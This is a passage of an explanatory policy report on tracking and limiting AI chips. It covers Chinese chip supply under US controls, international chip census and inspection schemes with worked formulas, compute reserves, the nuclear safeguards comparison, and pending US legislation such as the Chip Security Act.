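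Smaller developers may suffer more. Analysts at the investment bank Nomura expected independent AI laboratories, perhaps apart from DeepSeek, to have more trouble obtaining Nvidia chips than Alibaba or ByteDance, which already have more money and GPUs (The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*). An analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing capacity from larger rivals.

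These statements are early predictions by companies and analysts, not measurements of the rule's effect, and executives on an earnings call have reasons to reassure investors about revenue. There is some older evidence that domestic chips can delay training. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware.

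Chinese state media make the opposite case. Global Times (2026) quotes an industry analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up China's move to domestic chips. Another analyst in the article concedes that the gap between the best Chinese and US models could last "for quite some time", but thinks China can compete by making practical AI cheap and widely available.

Growth in China's chip industry is hard to attribute to US controls alone. Beijing has also pushed companies towards domestic chips and kept the H200s in Hong Kong. Tencent's capital spending rose from 52.8 billion yuan in the June quarter to 81.4 billion in the September quarter, before the remote-access rule existed.

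If Chinese companies lost all the capacity they rent abroad, about 1.03 million H100e, Huawei would need about 14 months at its 2026 rate of production to replace it. But Huawei would have made most of those chips anyway, so the rule would have to cause about 1 million H100e of extra production to offset the loss.

That is unlikely in the next year or two. SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. More demand will therefore mainly lengthen the queue until manufacturers build new factories and obtain more high-bandwidth memory. In the longer term, the extra revenue could pay for that expansion, and developers who have adapted their software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

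How fast China can expand its chip production depends partly on whether it can still buy foreign chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on those sales.

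## Accounting for chips under an international agreement

Export rules can succeed even if some chips get past them, because every chip they stop leaves the restricted country with less computing power. An agreement to limit frontier AI development leaves less room for error. If it bans training runs above a certain size, a government can break it by secretly keeping enough chips for one such run. Other governments would therefore want to know where nearly every chip is, and an estimate that could be 10% wrong would be of little use.

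No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

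Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments should build an "Off Switch", the ability to halt AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. The Off Switch would depend on the same account of chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites. Several small data centres could then do the work of a large one, and each would be harder to find. Chips come from a few factories where inspectors can count them.

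### How complete the count must be

The accuracy required depends on the size of the run that the agreement is meant to prevent:

**Largest tolerable gap = chips needed for one banned run ÷ chips in existence**

The 5e26 FLOP run in the earlier example needed 146,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 0.7% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the total had probably reached about 42 million, so the same run needed only 0.35% of it. A government that was willing to wait a year would need even fewer chips:

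| Banned run | H100e needed | Share of 20 million | Share of 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP in 100 days | 146,000 | 0.73% | 0.35% |
| 5e26 FLOP in one year | 40,000 | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 1e25 FLOP in 100 days | 2,900 | 0.015% | 0.007% |
| 1e24 FLOP in 100 days | 290 | 0.0015% | 0.0007% |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, and 8-bit arithmetic would halve them.

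Today's public estimates are far less accurate than this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much of the stock outsiders can trace. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million to a named company and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. That left 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners, enough for 23 of the 100-day runs at once. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e.

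Reaching the 1e24 FLOP threshold in a 100-day run takes only 290 H100e, which would fit in two racks of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would take four years to complete a 5e26 FLOP run, but only three days to reach 1e24 FLOP.

The 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft fits the draft's threshold fairly well, since sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 1e24 FLOP. But 19 such groups could do it in 100 days if their owner could link them efficiently, so inspectors would also have to watch for many small groups working together.

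### Building the account

The accounting would start with a census, using chip makers' records of how many chips should exist and owners' declarations of the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so a few declarations would cover most of the stock. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records with intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers' reports and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests looking for hidden sites in the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment.

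New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry in which each chip gets a unique identifier during production. They leave open how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is a "physically unclonable function", which uses a chip's physical characteristics as a fingerprint. Factories, assembly firms and data centres would then record the chip as it moves between them.

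A factory might also make chips without registering them. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring the manufacturing equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registering factories and data centres as well as chips.

After that, every seller and reseller would have to report transfers, and owners would also report chips that fail or that they destroy. If 5% of 42 million H100e failed in a year, owners would remove 2.1 million from the registry. If one in fourteen of those removals were false, owners would have enough unregistered working chips for the 100-day run. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips before owners could remove them from the registry.

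#### Comparing records with chips

Inspectors then visit data centres and compare the chips they find with the records:

**Unaccounted-for chips = starting stock + arrivals − departures − verified losses − chips found**

Suppose a country has 1 million registered H100s at the start of the year. It imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and proves that 60,000 have failed. It should have 1,290,000, but inspectors find 1,285,000, so 5,000 are unaccounted for. A 5e26 FLOP training run would take eight years on those 5,000 chips, but a 1e24 FLOP run would take only six days. Whether the gap is tolerable could therefore depend on the size of training run the agreement is meant to prevent.

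A gap between the recorded and counted totals doesn't show where the missing chips went, as the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips made clear, and it may just be a mistake in the records. Inspectors should match serial numbers as well as totals, because the totals would still match if 5,000 unregistered chips replaced 5,000 missing ones.

They would not have to check every chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of the secure devices that would monitor AI chips, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If n devices in the whole population are faulty and inspectors test a share p, the chance of catching at least one is:

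**Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If 1,000 devices are faulty, a random check of 1 in 1,000 devices has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. The same formula works for missing chips. If 290 registered chips were missing worldwide, a random check of 1% of the registry would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Random checks cannot find chips that were never in the registry, and a missing chip is weak evidence of cheating if honest mistakes are common. If only 0.1% of 42 million entries were wrong, inspectors would have 42,000 discrepancies to explain, more than the number of chips needed for a year-long 5e26 FLOP training run.

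#### Watching chips between inspections

If an owner moved chips to another site after inspectors had counted them, the inspectors could count them again there. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to make sure declared chips stay in their data centres. They believe governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they agreed to give each other access.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and measure how long it takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from elsewhere.

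### From location to use

A government could use chips in known locations to break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors verify part of the record. The operator must then show that the unverified chip time is not enough for a banned training run.

A data centre with 300,000 H100s has 30 million chip-days available over 100 days. A 5e26 FLOP training run takes 14.6 million chip-days, so inspectors can rule one out by verifying just over half of the chip time. A 1e24 FLOP run takes only about 29,000 chip-days, so they would have to verify 99.9% of the chip time to rule one out.

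*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who try to disguise their work. The software could help with the higher threshold but is much too inaccurate for the lower one.

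Another approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can serve users but cannot train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. One such group of H100s could still reach 1e24 FLOP in about 230 days, so the MIRI draft would need smaller groups or additional checks.

Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most useful for a treaty, such as a meter on each chip that counts its operations, are the least developed. According to estimates he cites, chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. The 42 million H100e already sold would still lack them, so governments could not avoid a census by waiting for chips that have them.

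Until such mechanisms exist, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten add that operators can switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This makes it easier to prevent misuse of known chips than to find hidden ones, though switching chips off could be very expensive for their owner.

### The nuclear comparison

Researchers often compare this system with controls on nuclear material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets the aim of giving early and reliable warning that a country is breaking the rules, an aim with a precedent in a 1946 report on nuclear security.

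Sastry and colleagues describe nuclear controls as a form of accounting. Governments and inspectors record who produces nuclear material, where it goes, and how people use and dispose of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects sites. Serial numbers and remote monitoring help track material between visits.

Nuclear experts also use the idea of "breakout time", the minimum time a state needs to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for AI is:

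**Breakout time = chip-days needed for a banned run ÷ chips outside the system**

With 146,000 hidden H100s, the breakout time for a 5e26 FLOP training run is 100 days. Annual inspections would come too late to stop the run, because a government could divert the chips just after one visit and finish before the next.

Chips are in some respects easier to control than nuclear materials and equipment. Each dual-use good on the main nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. Chips can also be counted exactly because they are separate objects, whereas inspectors at a uranium plant have to weigh and sample material in bulk, with some error in every measurement.

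Unlike uranium, chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them with radiation monitors. Inspectors can identify a sample of uranium by its radiation, but they cannot tell by looking at a chip what programs it has run. Enriched uranium also has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model.

The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest after a banned training run has finished. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can copy a trained model and run it with far less computing power than its training took. Returning the missing chips would not undo the violation. Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon also spreads easily, but anyone building one still needs the nuclear material.

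The nuclear system's record supports careful accounting for chips but gives no reason to expect it to be quick or complete. Governments built the nuclear system over decades, often after crises, and North Korea still obtained nuclear weapons. Ansari takes from the IAEA the practical standard that hardware should reveal tampering, even if it cannot withstand every attack by a state.

### Slowing the supply of new chips

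Governments could also slow AI development by limiting how many new chips reach developers. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to do this but recommend neither.

The simpler option is to cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. A cap would probably raise prices, which would hurt small buyers most, and chipmakers would have less reason to build factories. If governments later lifted the cap, output might take several years to recover. A cap would also give governments little control over who gets the chips.

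The alternative is a compute reserve, in which one government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and then sell them or rent them out over time. Chipmakers would keep their customers and their reason to expand. The reserve could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

In one version, officials would review the risks every six months. If AI was advancing too fast, they might release half of the chips buyers had ordered and hold the other half for at least another six months. Meanwhile, the reserve could use its chips for less risky work and recover part of the cost.

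The next table shows how these policies might work in 2027 if the stock is 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, unrestricted sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, and 5% of the starting stock fails during the year.

| Policy in 2027 | New H100e reaching users | Stock in users' hands at year's end | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 82 million | 133 million | 2.5× |
| Reserve keeps half | 41 million | 92 million | 1.7× |
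| Production stays at the 2026 level | 33 million | 83 million | 1.6× |
| Reserve releases nothing | None | 50 million | 0.95× |

A reserve slows the growth of usable compute, but it controls only new chips. Even if it releases none of them, owners keep the chips they already have, and that stock shrinks only through failures and retirements. To reduce usable compute faster, governments would have to take existing chips out of use. A reserve also doesn't stop developers from improving their algorithms and data.

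The reserve in the second row would end the year with 41 million H100e, about as many as chipmakers had sold in total by September 2026. Releasing them all at once would undo most of the delay. The reserve would also be expensive. Half of the roughly $196 billion that buyers spent on chips in 2025 is $98 billion. If chip prices fell by 30% a year, a stock worth that much would lose about $29 billion in value in the first year.

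### Objections and replies

One objection is that controls have come too late, because millions of chips are already in use. This is a strong argument against relying on a cap or reserve alone, but a weaker one against a census, since most existing chips belong to large companies that governments can identify. Rapid growth also weakens the objection, because if sales continued at their recent pace, today's chips would make up only about 40% of the stock a year from now.

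Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year. If the required computation halved every year, a run that takes 146,000 H100s today would take about 4,600 after five years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as larger runs produce better results. Controls could therefore delay dangerous capabilities and give society time to prepare. This is a stronger argument for an agreement to slow development than for one meant to prevent a particular capability for decades. Scher and colleagues want the longer delay, so their draft also restricts research into better algorithms and lets governments change the thresholds.

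They chose a low threshold partly because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. The threshold would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4e24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5e24. A lower threshold protects more against better algorithms, but it requires the much more complete count shown in the earlier table.

People could also train models on consumer chips such as gaming GPUs. Sastry and colleagues would still exempt these chips, because tracking them would intrude on far more people. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Linking many gaming GPUs would be inefficient, but Sastry and colleagues accept that a determined group might do it anyway. If consumer chips became good enough for dangerous training, governments would have to rely more on other measures.

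Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now, because, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, plants capable of making leading AI chips are too large and complex to hide. Less advanced factories could become a problem if dangerous training needed less compute, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres that used their chips. Tracking chipmaking equipment would also help.

Even with a perfect count of chips, there would still be objections about cost and the concentration of power. A registry would contain valuable commercial and military information, making it a target for spies. Officials running a reserve could favour some companies or countries, and governments might use their control of chips to suppress dissent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some authoritarian risks, gives up useful AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry. They consider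 these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race to superintelligence, a judgement that depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting controls to large amounts of AI compute and reviewing them at least once a year. They also call for protection of private data, public reports and the right to challenge decisions in court. These safeguards are easier to combine with a high threshold, because an agreement that covers groups of 17 H100s would reach many universities and small companies.

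### Steps towards chip tracking in late 2026

The closest the US has come to putting a chip-location system into law is the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Reports disagree about what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes mandatory location verification, while ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force chipmakers to install tracking technology. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), explains the difference. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips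 sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be location reporting by the chip itself, or periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.

The draft's options include an inventory, which produces an independent count, and a company's own statement, which mostly repeats what the company has already told its supplier. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. This is a serious weakness, because an owner who knows the date can bring chips back in time for the count.

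Industry's view of the technology is also unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

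Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act. They also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the defence act, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

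The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it. Several of the treaty proposals also rely on whistleblowers to report chips missing from the records.

Even if both bills become law, they will not produce a worldwide count of AI chips. The Chip Security Act covers American chips abroad, so it leaves out the large stock inside the United States and the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make. An agreement between the United States and China would have to open both stocks to inspection.
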